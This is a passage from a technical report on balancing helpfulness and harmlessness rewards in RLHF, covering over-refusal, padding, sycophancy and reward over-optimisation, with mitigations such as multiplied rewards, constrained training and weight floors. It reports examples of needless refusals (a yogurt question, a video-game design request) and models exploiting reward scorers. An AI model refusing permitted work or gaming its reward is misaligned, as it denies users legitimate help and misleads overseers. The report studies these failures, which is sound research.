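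The most recent releases show mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports high rates of harmless replies and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. On cybersecurity tasks, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is also more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer unnecessary caveats. All these results come from the companies' own tests, on prompts that outsiders can't examine.

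The relation between safety and over-refusal has therefore probably weakened across models, but developers who improve one can still make the other worse. The older pattern is clearer in smaller open models. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models over-refuse markedly after safety training, and that its own method still causes some refusals of benign requests.

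### Helpful-only variants

Anthropic also makes versions of its models that it does not release. The Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 system cards both mention a "helpful-only" version, which "does not include any safeguards". Such a version is useful for testing because a model's refusal to do a dangerous task is little evidence of whether it could do it. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the finished Opus 5 refused, while its helpful-only version attempted the tasks but remained well below the ability needed to run a campaign on its own. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared too easy.

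Both cards describe compliant, capable models. Neither card's summary mentions padding or incoherent text, and a version that produced either would be poorly suited to measuring dangerous abilities. Anthropic checked for subtler problems by having another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to its account quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from several versions of Opus 4.6, including a helpful-only one.

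Earlier models fit this pattern. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, which its developer had intentionally left unmoderated, answered nearly all the safe questions and complied with even the most unsafe ones. They also report that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully to unsafe prompts until OpenAI trained later versions to refuse.

But a helpful-only model may not be a true corner policy. Removing harmlessness training sets one weight to zero, and Anthropic doesn't say how many rewards remain. If accuracy, working code and clear writing all have separate rewards, balancing them could prevent the padding and flattery that a single learned score encourages. The model's good behaviour would then be evidence that dropping harmlessness causes compliance, but not that one helpfulness reward is safe to optimise alone. Sycophancy is also easy to miss in tests of dangerous capabilities,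 because they score whether a task succeeded.

### What outside observation can establish

Observational evidence is strongest when it provides a counterexample. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refuses few safe requests and seldom helps with harmful ones. This shows that safety doesn't require heavy over-refusal, whatever reward weights the model was trained with. Similarly, the GPT-4o update shows that a serious shift in behaviour can pass a large developer's tests.

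Tracing a behaviour back to a preference weight is much harder, because refusals can come from outside the trained model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has extra safeguards, including classifiers that Anthropic expects to block some benign requests. Someone who counted refusals could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had trained the two differently. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that one add-on defence led to full refusals of more than half of the safe XSTest questions for a Gemma model. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can make the refusal boundary more conservative for users it considers high-risk, so two people could measure different refusal rates on the same model.

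Released models are also a selected sample. OpenAI and Anthropic both test candidates before release, and a model that refused everything or padded every answer would probably fail. The rarity of collapse among released assistants is therefore weak evidence of how often it occurs in training. OpenAI released a sycophantic model in April 2025 partly because the people who tried it liked it, an advantage that a model that refused every request would not have had.

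Developers could settle much of this with experiments they can already run. OpenAI, for example, could retrain the April update with the same memory and data changes but with the thumbs signal at several weights, including zero, and measure sycophancy in each version. If sycophancy rose with the weight, the signal would be the cause. If it stayed high at zero, the other changes would have to explain it.

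## Mitigation by changing how rewards are defined and combined

Developers can reduce the risk of collapse by changing how they combine the rewards or what each one measures. Multiplying two scores, or maximising one subject to a limit on the other, largely removes the corners, where one reward has all the weight, because neither score can be ignored. When one reward does have all the weight, better labels, a correction for length and a stronger KL penalty reduce the damage from training on it.

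The best-documented remedy is the safety training OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, in which the helpfulness reward is multiplied by the safety reward. In a controlled comparison, it produced more helpful replies than refusal-based training without making them less safe overall. Most of these remedies also reduce steerability, the range of behaviour people can choose by changing the reward weights.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

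OpenAI calls its method safe-completion training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

r = h × s.

The safety score s is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

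The table applies several rules to three replies to a risky request. The scores are illustrative.

| Reply | h | s | Harmlessness corner | Helpfulness corner | Equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe full answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When harmlessness has all the weight, the refusal and the partial answer score the same, so the choice between them depends on the starting model's existing tendencies. When helpfulness has all the weight, the unsafe answer scores highest. Multiplying the two rewards puts the safe partial answer first by a clear margin. A weighted sum also puts it first at any helpfulness weight between 0 and about 0.71, but multiplying removes the need to find a suitable weight.

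The product can still favor a less safe answer. A full answer with a minor violation, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would beat the safe partial answer by 0.7 to 0.6. The product is also 0 whenever either score is 0, so a bare refusal that scored 0 for helpfulness would earn no more than dangerous instructions. OpenAI's definition of indirect helpfulness avoids this by giving a clear, well-reasoned refusal a positive score.

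Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. A reasoning model judged whether each reply was safe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The controlled comparison used two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained on when to refuse and the other on safe completion, with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training.

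The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so the gain on malicious prompts probably came from replacing bare refusals with more informative ones. The model gave unsafe replies slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were less severe.

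Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the same two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point.

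OpenAI's released models showed larger differences. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to the biology prompts as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older, refusal-trained o3. But these two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication. Safe-completion training begins with examples that teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with suggestions, and these examples could account for part of the gain. Comparing the safe-completion model with one trained on the same examples but rewarded with a weighted sum would isolate the effect. The refusal-trained model also had the same general training as the safe-completion model, so it was not a harmlessness corner policy.

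The formula has no preference weights, so users can't adjust them to get more caution or more detail. Developers could add weights as exponents, h^a × s^b, which amounts to a weighted sum of log h and log s. Setting one exponent to 0 would then give the other reward all the weight again. OpenAI can still steer the model by redefining safety, as it did when it revised its policy on wrongdoing to permit general information and forbid replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm.

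### Giving the weakest score the most influence

Another rule is to take the lowest score. For the three replies in the table, the minimum gives the same results as the product. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict version for models that play characters:

r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity).

Each score is 0 or 1, so a reply gets a reward only if it has the right format, an acceptable length and enough novelty. A policy can't make up for failing one test by doing well on another. But a near miss gets no more reward than a complete failure. These models are trained with GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt, so the reward provides no learning signal when every reply fails some test.

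Wang and colleagues proposed a smoother rule in *Transforming and Combining Rewards* (2024). They pass each reward through a log-sigmoid function before adding them:

r = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ).

Here rᵢʳᵉᶠ is a reference score for reward i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ) is the probability that people would prefer the reply to one with the reference score. The sum is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. If the preferences for each quality are independent, that product is the probability that people would prefer the reply on all of them.

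The slope of each term is σ(rᵢʳᵉᶠ − rᵢ), which is close to 1 when the score is far below its reference and close to 0 when it is far above. Suppose a reply is 4 points above the reference for harmlessness and 2 points below it for helpfulness. A small improvement in helpfulness then raises the total about 49 times as much as an equal improvement in harmlessness, so a policy that already refuses safely gets almost no extra reward for refusing more emphatically.

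For the phishing request in Vu and colleagues' study, the refusal scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness, while the safe alternative scored 11.81 and 12.31. Under the rule, with both references at 0, the refusal's total is −5.07 and the alternative's is nearly 0, which is far higher.

In this case, the log-sigmoid transformation also helps when harmlessness has all the weight. Both replies are so far above the reference that their transformed harmlessness scores differ by less than 0.00001. With β at 0.1, training on these scores would leave the starting model's preference between the two safe replies almost unchanged, whereas the raw gap of 6.19 points would make the refusal overwhelmingly likely.

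This result depends on the reference. If the harmlessness reference were 15 instead of 0, the safe alternative would fall below it and the refusal would again score much higher. Zero is a natural choice for the Beaver cost model, which is trained to put the boundary between safe and harmful there. The helpfulness scale has no such zero, so developers have to choose a reference, such as the score of an acceptable reply. Saturation also limits steering, because changing the weights has little effect once a policy is well above both references.

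### A limit on harm in place of a weight

Safe RLHF treats harm as a constraint. Dai and colleagues maximise the average helpfulness reward R subject to a limit c₀ on the average cost C:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ c₀.

They turn this into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that acts as the price of harm:

E[R] − λ (E[C] − c₀).

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harmlessness λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The method is therefore MORLHF with weights that adjust automatically during training. Helpfulness always keeps some weight, and the weight on harmlessness approaches zero only while the policy stays within the limit.

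According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), when λ is fixed, the best policy is the closed-form optimum for the reward R − λC, apart from exploration bonuses. Because R − λC is not divided by 1 + λ, raising λ also weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of their procedure, with the limit set to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On their test prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo scores based on human evaluations rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The constraint can't account for all of these gains, because each round also used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

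Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with policies trained on a fixed-weight sum, R − νC. They tried seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100, which correspond to harmlessness weights from about 1% to 99%. At 0.5 and below, or at 5 and above, the policies over-optimised one quality and did worse on the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better but still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The weights alone may not explain how badly the extreme settings did. If the experiment used the sum exactly as written, a ν of 100 also made the KL penalty about a hundred times weaker relative to the rewards.

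The constraint applies to the average reply, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail seriously on some replies. In Vu and colleagues' study, a refusal to give a senator's home address had a cost of −15.13, while a reply with a purported address had a cost of 30.25. A policy that refused twice for every time it gave an address would have an average cost just below 0 and satisfy the first-round limit. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to meet the limit, but they switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every reply will.

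Liang and colleagues' tests on benign questions showed that Safe RLHF doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal either. Its limit applies only to how harmful the policy is, so only the helpfulness reward can keep the policy from becoming too cautious.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that process images as well as text. They found that ordinary updates of λ could make the model collapse, so they capped λ. During training, λ quickly rose to the cap, stayed there while unsafe replies became rarer, and eventually fell to zero. The cap keeps helpfulness from losing nearly all its weight if the policy struggles to meet the safety limit.

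Ji and colleagues' test of fixed multipliers provides some of the most direct evidence of degenerate text. With Qwen2-VL-7B, performance depended heavily on the multiplier, and in extreme cases the model produced "illogical outputs and even gibberish". They don't give examples or say whether this happened with very high or very low multipliers. When the multiplier, λ, could adjust, the trained model won about 70% of comparisons with the original model on both helpfulness and safety, whatever λ's starting value.

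A constrained policy may be much less safe than one trained for safety alone. On BeaverTails-V, a set of image-and-text prompts, a LLaVA-1.5-7B policy trained with PPO on safety alone won 95.7% of safety comparisons with its starting model, while the constrained policy won 57.9%. On another benchmark, SPA-VL, the figures were 94.7% and 62.0%. Some loss is expected, because a constraint does not push the policy to become safer once it is within the limit.

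In these methods, developers steer by setting the limit before training. A different limit requires another training run, and users can't change it afterwards.

### Stopping before a reward becomes misleading

A constraint can also limit the reward that a policy is trying to maximise. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, keep each reward within the range where a higher score still means better text. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used other automatic measures of language quality and diversity to test true quality.

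They first trained policies on each reward alone, with no KL penalty. In both cases true quality rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward score at the peak the "proxy point". Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, uses these points as targets θᵢ:

minimise KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[rᵢ] = θᵢ for every reward i.

The policy changes as little as possible while bringing every reward to its target. This gave better final quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and quality stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The best targets depended on how the two rewards interacted, so finding each reward's peak separately worked less well than finding the peaks together.

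With a single reward, setting a target is another way to choose β, because the policy that achieves a given average reward with the smallest KL divergence is the closed-form optimum at some value of β. In the invented cleaning-products example, where the reward model overrates padding, true helpfulness at the helpfulness corner peaks at 1.85, when β is about 0.43 and the reward model's average score is 2.11. Setting the target 10% below that score would give a true helpfulness of about 1.74. No policy could reach a target 10% above it, and continued training toward that target would produce a policy that always gives the padded answer, with a true helpfulness of 1.7.

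*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to a single learned reward model, so developers can apply it directly to a corner policy. But finding the target requires a trustworthy measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues could compute theirs automatically, whereas developers of a chat assistant would need people or a strong AI judge. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that constraints might also prevent outputs from collapsing, because a constrained problem can require a policy to vary its choices, but they leave this for future work.

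The training can also be unstable. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that for methods of this kind, theory guarantees convergence only for the averages of the policy and multipliers over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem when one reward is primary and the others must reach minimum levels. A minimum for helpfulness would rule out a policy that refuses everything, as long as it is set above that policy's helpfulness score.

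A stronger KL penalty is the simplest fix, but it reduces steerability for every reward at once. In the cleaning-products example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 narrows the gap between the two corners in mean helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, from 2.94 points to 0.79. The penalty also doesn't correct the reward itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that the penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking.

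Combining the KL penalty with several reward models may reduce performance less than the penalty alone. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, 2024) tests conservative scoring, which lowers a reply's reward when the reward models score it differently. With PPO, conservative scoring always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. For example, if they were all trained on labels that favour refusals, they will all score refusals highest.

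### Labels that don't favour empty refusals

Better labels change what a policy trained only on harmlessness learns. Ji and colleagues rate the safety of replies from −3 (extremely harmful) to 3. In their training data, a basic refusal without guidance scores 0 or 1. GPT-4o judges the finished models under stricter instructions, where a refusal without explanation always scores 0. A brief reason can raise the score to 1, and higher scores require detailed reasoning that discourages harm or guides the user towards something safer.

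If a reward model reproduced this scale, training for harmlessness alone would favour a reasoned alternative over an empty refusal. Even with β at 1, the difference between scores of 0 and 2 would multiply the alternative's odds by 7.4. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. Before training, the model's reply is only that it can't assist. After training, the reply describes manipulation as unethical and suggests honest ways to influence people, and the judge rates it as both safer and more helpful.

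The policies trained for safety alone suggest that labels can prevent collapse if they don't treat bare refusals as fully harmless. A Qwen2-VL-7B policy trained this way won 45.6% of helpfulness comparisons with its starting model on one benchmark, and a LLaVA-1.6-7B policy won 55.4% on another. The judge's instructions give a simple refusal 0 for helpfulness, so a policy that refused everything should have lost most comparisons unless the starting model also refused very often. But Ji and colleagues didn't train a matching policy with labels that do treat bare refusals as fully harmless, so we can't tell how much of this result is due to the labels.

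If the new labels reserve the highest harmlessness scores for responses with a thorough explanation, a corner policy may learn to lecture. Well-intentioned rules can produce stock text, as they did in Anthropic's over-trained constitutional models, which added the same reassurances to most replies. The scale also has no obvious place for an ordinary answer to a safe question, because the question contains no harm to discourage. Without a separate rule for such questions, developers might train a model to add warnings to harmless advice.

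OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, address the wording of refusals more directly. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as dividing a safety policy into clauses that provide detailed feedback. In general form, such a reward is

r(x, y) + Σ wⱼφⱼ(x, y),

where φⱼ records whether the reply satisfies clause j and wⱼ is the credit or penalty for it. One clause could give credit for declining a dangerous request and another could subtract credit for a judgemental tone. The original study compared this approach with a helpful-only model and with a model trained on human safety labels. The second comparison is the relevant one for labels, because both models receive safety training and differ in where the feedback comes from.

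These repairs keep the preference weights, so they preserve more steerability than multiplying the rewards does. But they also make the two ends of the scale less distinct. A harmlessness score that gives credit for useful guidance includes some helpfulness, so a user who puts all the weight on harmlessness no longer gets harmlessness alone.

### Taking length out of the helpfulness reward

At the helpfulness corner, the corresponding repair is to stop rewarding length for its own sake. ODIN (2024) separates length from quality in the reward, so that training can use the quality score alone. In simplified form,

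r = r_quality + r_length,

and the policy maximises only r_quality.

In the cleaning-products example, the reward model gives the padded answer 2.3 points, although its true helpfulness is 1.7. If the extra 0.6 points were all due to length and the correction removed them, the full answer would lead by 0.3 points instead of trailing by 0.3. Its share at the helpfulness corner, with β at 0.1, would rise from 11% to 98%. The correction would completely fix the problem in this example without a second reward or any loss of steerability.

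Length bias is harder to correct in real answers because useful detail also takes space. A method that removes every association between length and reward may penalise explanations that a reader needs. Fein and colleagues saw signs of this overcorrection in several newer reward models, and Lamparth and colleagues tried a length penalty that made their policy overconfident.

The KuaiRP reward checks only whether a reply's length falls within a permitted range, so it favors neither shorter nor longer replies within that range. This suits role-play, where developers can decide on a reasonable length in advance. A general assistant would need different limits for a question about a date and a request for an essay, and a policy could still pad its replies up to the limit.

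## Mitigation by changing which weights are trained and offered

Developers can also leave the rewards alone and change the ends of the weight scale. The simplest change is a weight floor, which gives every reward a small minimum weight whatever the user chooses. The case for a floor rests on theory and on experiments designed for other purposes, and both suggest that a floor of 0.1 would reduce some refusals but do little about padding. Other methods train on mixtures of rewards, adjust the weights while the model writes, or move an over-trained policy partway back towards its starting model. Most published results are reward scores, which give little direct evidence about refusals or padding.

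### A floor under every weight

Suppose a slider runs from 0 (all helpfulness) to 1 (all harmlessness). With a floor of 0.1, a setting of t gives harmlessness a weight of 0.1 + 0.8t, so the slider really runs from 0.1 to 0.9. With N rewards and a floor of ε, the general rule is

wᵢ = ε + (1 − Nε) tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the share that the user requests for reward i. The more rewards there are, the more choice a floor removes. With three rewards and a floor of 0.1, the highest possible weight is 0.8, and with ten rewards users have no choice left.

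Setting a minimum weight for each reward breaks ties between empty and useful replies, and when one reward has nearly all the weight, giving a little to the other lowers the first only slightly. This helps only if the second reward penalises the failure. In the cleaning-products example, a helpfulness weight of 0.1 cut refusals from 56% to 5%. But with β at 0.1, a harmlessness weight of 0.1 lowered the share of padded answers only from 89% to 84%, because the harmlessness reward gives padded and concise answers nearly the same score.

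Real reward scores suggest that a floor of 0.1 may also be too low for refusals. It would change the preferred reply in only one of the five pairs from Vu and colleagues' study. Changing all five would take a floor above 0.42, which would leave users almost no room to adjust the weights. For the same study's request for a senator's home address, the refusal has the higher weighted sum only if harmlessness has a weight of at least 0.18, so it would still lose when helpfulness has a weight of 0.9.

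Quality can also drop well before one reward has all the weight. When Lee and colleagues rescored HH-RLHF replies with independent reward models, every method's replies got worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness in the half of the range where harmlessness had more weight. They attribute this to needless refusals. If the problem covers half the range, a minimum weight of 0.1 excludes only the most extreme part of it.

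### A neutral target in the prompt

If a model reads weights from its prompt, developers can apply a floor to the weights by never writing "100% harmless, 0% helpful". Rewards-in-Context needs a different change because it translates a weight of 0.1 into a target score far below average, so developers who only applied a floor would still be requesting an unhelpful reply.

Developers could instead start the target range at the average score of 0. With two rewards and a maximum of +4, a reward with a weight w below one half would get a target of 8w, which is 0 when w is 0 and 0.8 when w is 0.1. Yang and colleagues did not test a formula like this, so how well it would work is unclear.

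Even average helpfulness may be hard for the model to reach. If the two scores are again roughly normal with a correlation of −0.65, replies with a harmlessness score of +4 would average −2.6 for helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.76. A helpfulness target of 0 would be 3.4 standard deviations above that average, so the model would have seen few examples to learn from.

Another option is to omit the helpfulness score from some training prompts, so that a missing score means any level of helpfulness. That would be closer to a true weight of 0. But a model trained on data like these would learn that very harmless replies are usually unhelpful. Developers who want useful replies at the harmlessness end would have to request them and include enough examples of them in the training data.

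### Component models trained on mixtures

The two ends of a rewarded soup are single-reward models. *Bone Soups* (2025), by Xie and colleagues, instead trains each component model on a mixture of rewards before merging. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, one component is trained with 70% of the weight on the first reward and 30% on the second, and the other with the reverse. The merging step then corrects for this skew.

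If the correction is linear, a user who requests weight w on the first reward gets a merged model with share s of the first component, where 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = w. For w = 0.7, the merged model is the first component. For w = 1, the shares are 1.75 and −0.75, so the merged model lies outside the range between the two components. No component was trained on one reward alone, but a user who asks for all the weight on one reward gets a model extrapolated from the components. Developers could avoid extrapolating by offering only weights from 0.3 to 0.7.

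The same calculation suggests why the method can be fragile. If the components train on 60/40 mixtures, reaching a corner takes shares of 3 and −2, which greatly magnify any random difference between two similar models. Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at some mixtures, especially 60/40, the mixture they say the original paper recommends.

When the method works, it beats ordinary merging. On Reddit summaries, *Bone Soups* reports a clear advantage over rewarded soups and over a method that mixes the predictions of single-reward models. Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume, but its front had only six points and its control was poor. Lee and colleagues also found that Bone Soups outperformed rewarded soups, as the table in the next part shows. They left out an extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set.

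### Letting an adversary choose the training weights

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains one prompt-conditioned model and adjusts how often it trains on each weighting. At first, all weightings are equally likely. At each step, the model answers eight prompts under randomly drawn weightings, and an algorithm raises the probability of weightings with lower weighted rewards. The model then trains on a larger batch drawn from the new distribution. This is meant to improve the model on the weightings where it currently performs worst.

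The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the lowest weighted reward at any setting in the harmlessness–helpfulness sweep. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, Reddit summaries | Worst-served weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
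| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO also used the least computing power, 8.95 GPU hours for the harmlessness–helpfulness task compared with about 102 for eleven separately trained policies.

These scores don't show that MAESTRO prevents collapse at the corners. The harmlessness–helpfulness prompts come from BeaverTails, where refusing is often correct. The adversary is also unlikely to correct needless refusals like the one about yogurt, because it searches for weightings with low weighted reward, and the harmlessness model used in training scores refusals highly. It can therefore overlook a weighting where the policy refuses everything.

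One of Lee and colleagues' ablations comes closest to testing a floor on the weights during training. They replaced the adversary with three fixed distributions of weightings. In the most centred, a Dirichlet distribution with both parameters at 5, one of the two rewards gets a weight below 0.1 in about 0.2% of draws. The figure is 20% when all weightings are equally likely and about 41% for the distribution concentrated near the extremes.

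For harmlessness and helpfulness, the centred distribution worked best of the three, and its front spanned as wide a range as MAESTRO's, so the model could learn to respond to the weights with almost no training near the corners. For humour and helpfulness, the centred distribution worked worst and its front collapsed, while training near the edges restored the range. A training floor could therefore do almost no harm for one pair of rewards but make the model unresponsive to the weights for another. The centred distribution is stricter than a floor, since it also makes moderately unequal weights uncommon. Lee and colleagues don't print replies from these models, so it is unclear whether less training near the corners also meant fewer needless refusals.

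### Adjusting the weights during generation

*MATO* needs no extra training or separate reward models. For each objective, it compares how likely a token is when the prompt describes that objective with how likely it is otherwise. The logarithm of the ratio serves as a reward, and MATO adds these rewards up as the reply grows. It then adjusts the user's weights by the rule

new weight ∝ initial weight × e^(−accumulated reward / τ).

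An objective that has fallen behind gains weight, and a larger τ keeps the weights closer to the user's choice. If a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and humour 0.1, and helpfulness leads by 2 points partway through the reply, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12 with τ at 10. With τ at 1, the value used in the experiments, they become 0.55 and 0.45.

Because the rule multiplies the initial weight, a weight of 0 stays at 0. MATO therefore can't restore an objective that a corner setting has removed, although a separate prompt that lists every objective and its initial weight still influences the reply. A minimum weight above 0 would let the adjustment work, and it could be small because the rule can raise the weight when a reply neglects the objective.

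The measured benefit is small. In an ablation with Qwen3-0.6B, GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four equally weighted preferences. Adjusting the weights raised the average score of the worst-served preference from 1.80 to 1.87. Because the test used equally weighted preferences, it provides little evidence about behaviour near a corner. MATO also takes about 0.16 seconds per token, three times as long as a model trained with MORLHF, or 0.12 seconds if its calculations run in parallel.

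In a comparison on HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B, trained methods responded smoothly to changes in the helpfulness and humour weights but generally scored lower than methods without training. According to the paper, trained methods are also more prone to exploit weaknesses in reward models without giving meaningful replies. In one example, the prompt is a request for a story about nuclear physics, and humour has 0.7 of the weight. The MORLHF policy replies that it isn't sure it should tell one and isn't an expert, then starts repeating itself. MATO produces a story about a scientist who tries to get energy from breakfast cereal.

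The MORLHF reply contains no joke, even though humour has most of the weight. The humour scorer may be partly responsible, since Lee and colleagues use the same scorer and say that it gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations. The reply is also degenerate at a helpfulness weight of 0.3, so a minimum weight of 0.1 would not have prevented the problem. This is a single example, chosen to show MATO's advantages.

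### Scaling a behaviour up or down

The preference vectors that Liang and colleagues extract from pairs of models offer another kind of control:

θ = θ_base + η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless.

Here φ is the parameter difference for each quality, and η is its strength. The strengths don't have to sum to 1, so a user can increase harmlessness without reducing helpfulness. A strength of 0 leaves the base model's behaviour unchanged, while a negative strength pushes the model away from that quality.

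Liang and colleagues varied the strengths of the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, and both qualities changed smoothly in the intended directions. A finer sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs. When they raised both strengths together, the scores peaked near 1. The model kept its performance on common-sense questions within a reasonable range of strengths. The two vectors point in partly similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.40), which may explain why the trade-offs were mild.

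In a human evaluation, the model with both strengths at 1 won 77.5% of comparisons for helpfulness and 52.2% for harmlessness. Rewarded soups won 38.4% and 58.6%. Liang and colleagues report refusal rates only at the default strength of 1, so it is unknown how refusals change as the harmlessness strength rises. At the default, the Llama-3.1-8B model refused 10.1% of benign questions. Two other DPO-based methods refused fewer, 6.5% and 6.7%, but scored far lower for harmlessness.

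A model that keeps both qualities can still be overcautious. One user asked how to design the escape in a video game about robbing a shop. The model suggested hidden pathways to an exit when it used the harmlessness vector alone, but with both vectors it said that one can't design a game involving any cruel behaviour, even simulated.

Scaling a single trained change down is the same as interpolating back towards the starting model. WARP, a 2024 method from researchers at Google DeepMind, includes this as its last step, after averaging several trained policies. If s is the share of the trained model, the result is

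θ = θ_start + s(θ_trained − θ_start).

Averaging a corner policy's parameters with the starting model's could soften the policy, because it approximates mixing their log-probabilities. Giving the optimal policy a share s of that mix and the starting model the rest produces π₀(y) e^(s r(y)/β) after rescaling. This is the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of β/s, so mixing in the starting model's log-probabilities is equivalent to training with a stronger KL penalty.

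In the cleaning-products example, where the reward model overrates padding, an interpolation share of 0.23 raises true helpfulness at the helpfulness corner from 1.73 to 1.85, while a harmlessness floor of 0.1 raises it only to 1.75. Interpolation works better because it weakens the faulty reward, whereas the floor adds a second reward that padding barely affects. At the harmlessness corner, a share of 0.1 cuts refusals from 56% to 14%, but mean harmlessness also falls from 0.95 to 0.66.

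Developers still need an independent measure of quality to choose the share. The DPO vectors peaked near full strength, so scaling them down would have lowered both scores. Liang and colleagues' PPO versions, which refused about 70% or more of benign questions, are better candidates for scaling down. Measuring their refusals at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would take little compute, because changing the strength requires no retraining.

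### Should users get the corner they ask for?

A floor gives someone who asks for harmlessness alone something else, which conflicts with He and colleagues' aim of matching the user's preference. Some extreme requests are reasonable. Researchers who test dangerous capabilities need a model without safeguards, and a school might accept many needless refusals to avoid one harmful answer. An undisclosed floor would mislead such users about what the control does.

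People who choose "100% harmless" presumably want harmless replies rather than the highest score from a particular reward model. A refusal to discuss yogurt doesn't give them that. The strongest evidence is the fall in harmlessness that Lee and colleagues found with independent scorers, which suggests that these policies were failing even at the quality the user had asked for. The image experiments with rewarded soups also suggest this, though neither result is conclusive. If the reward is accurate and training is complete, a corner policy maximises its penalised objective, and any floor on the weights then gives up a little of what the user requested.

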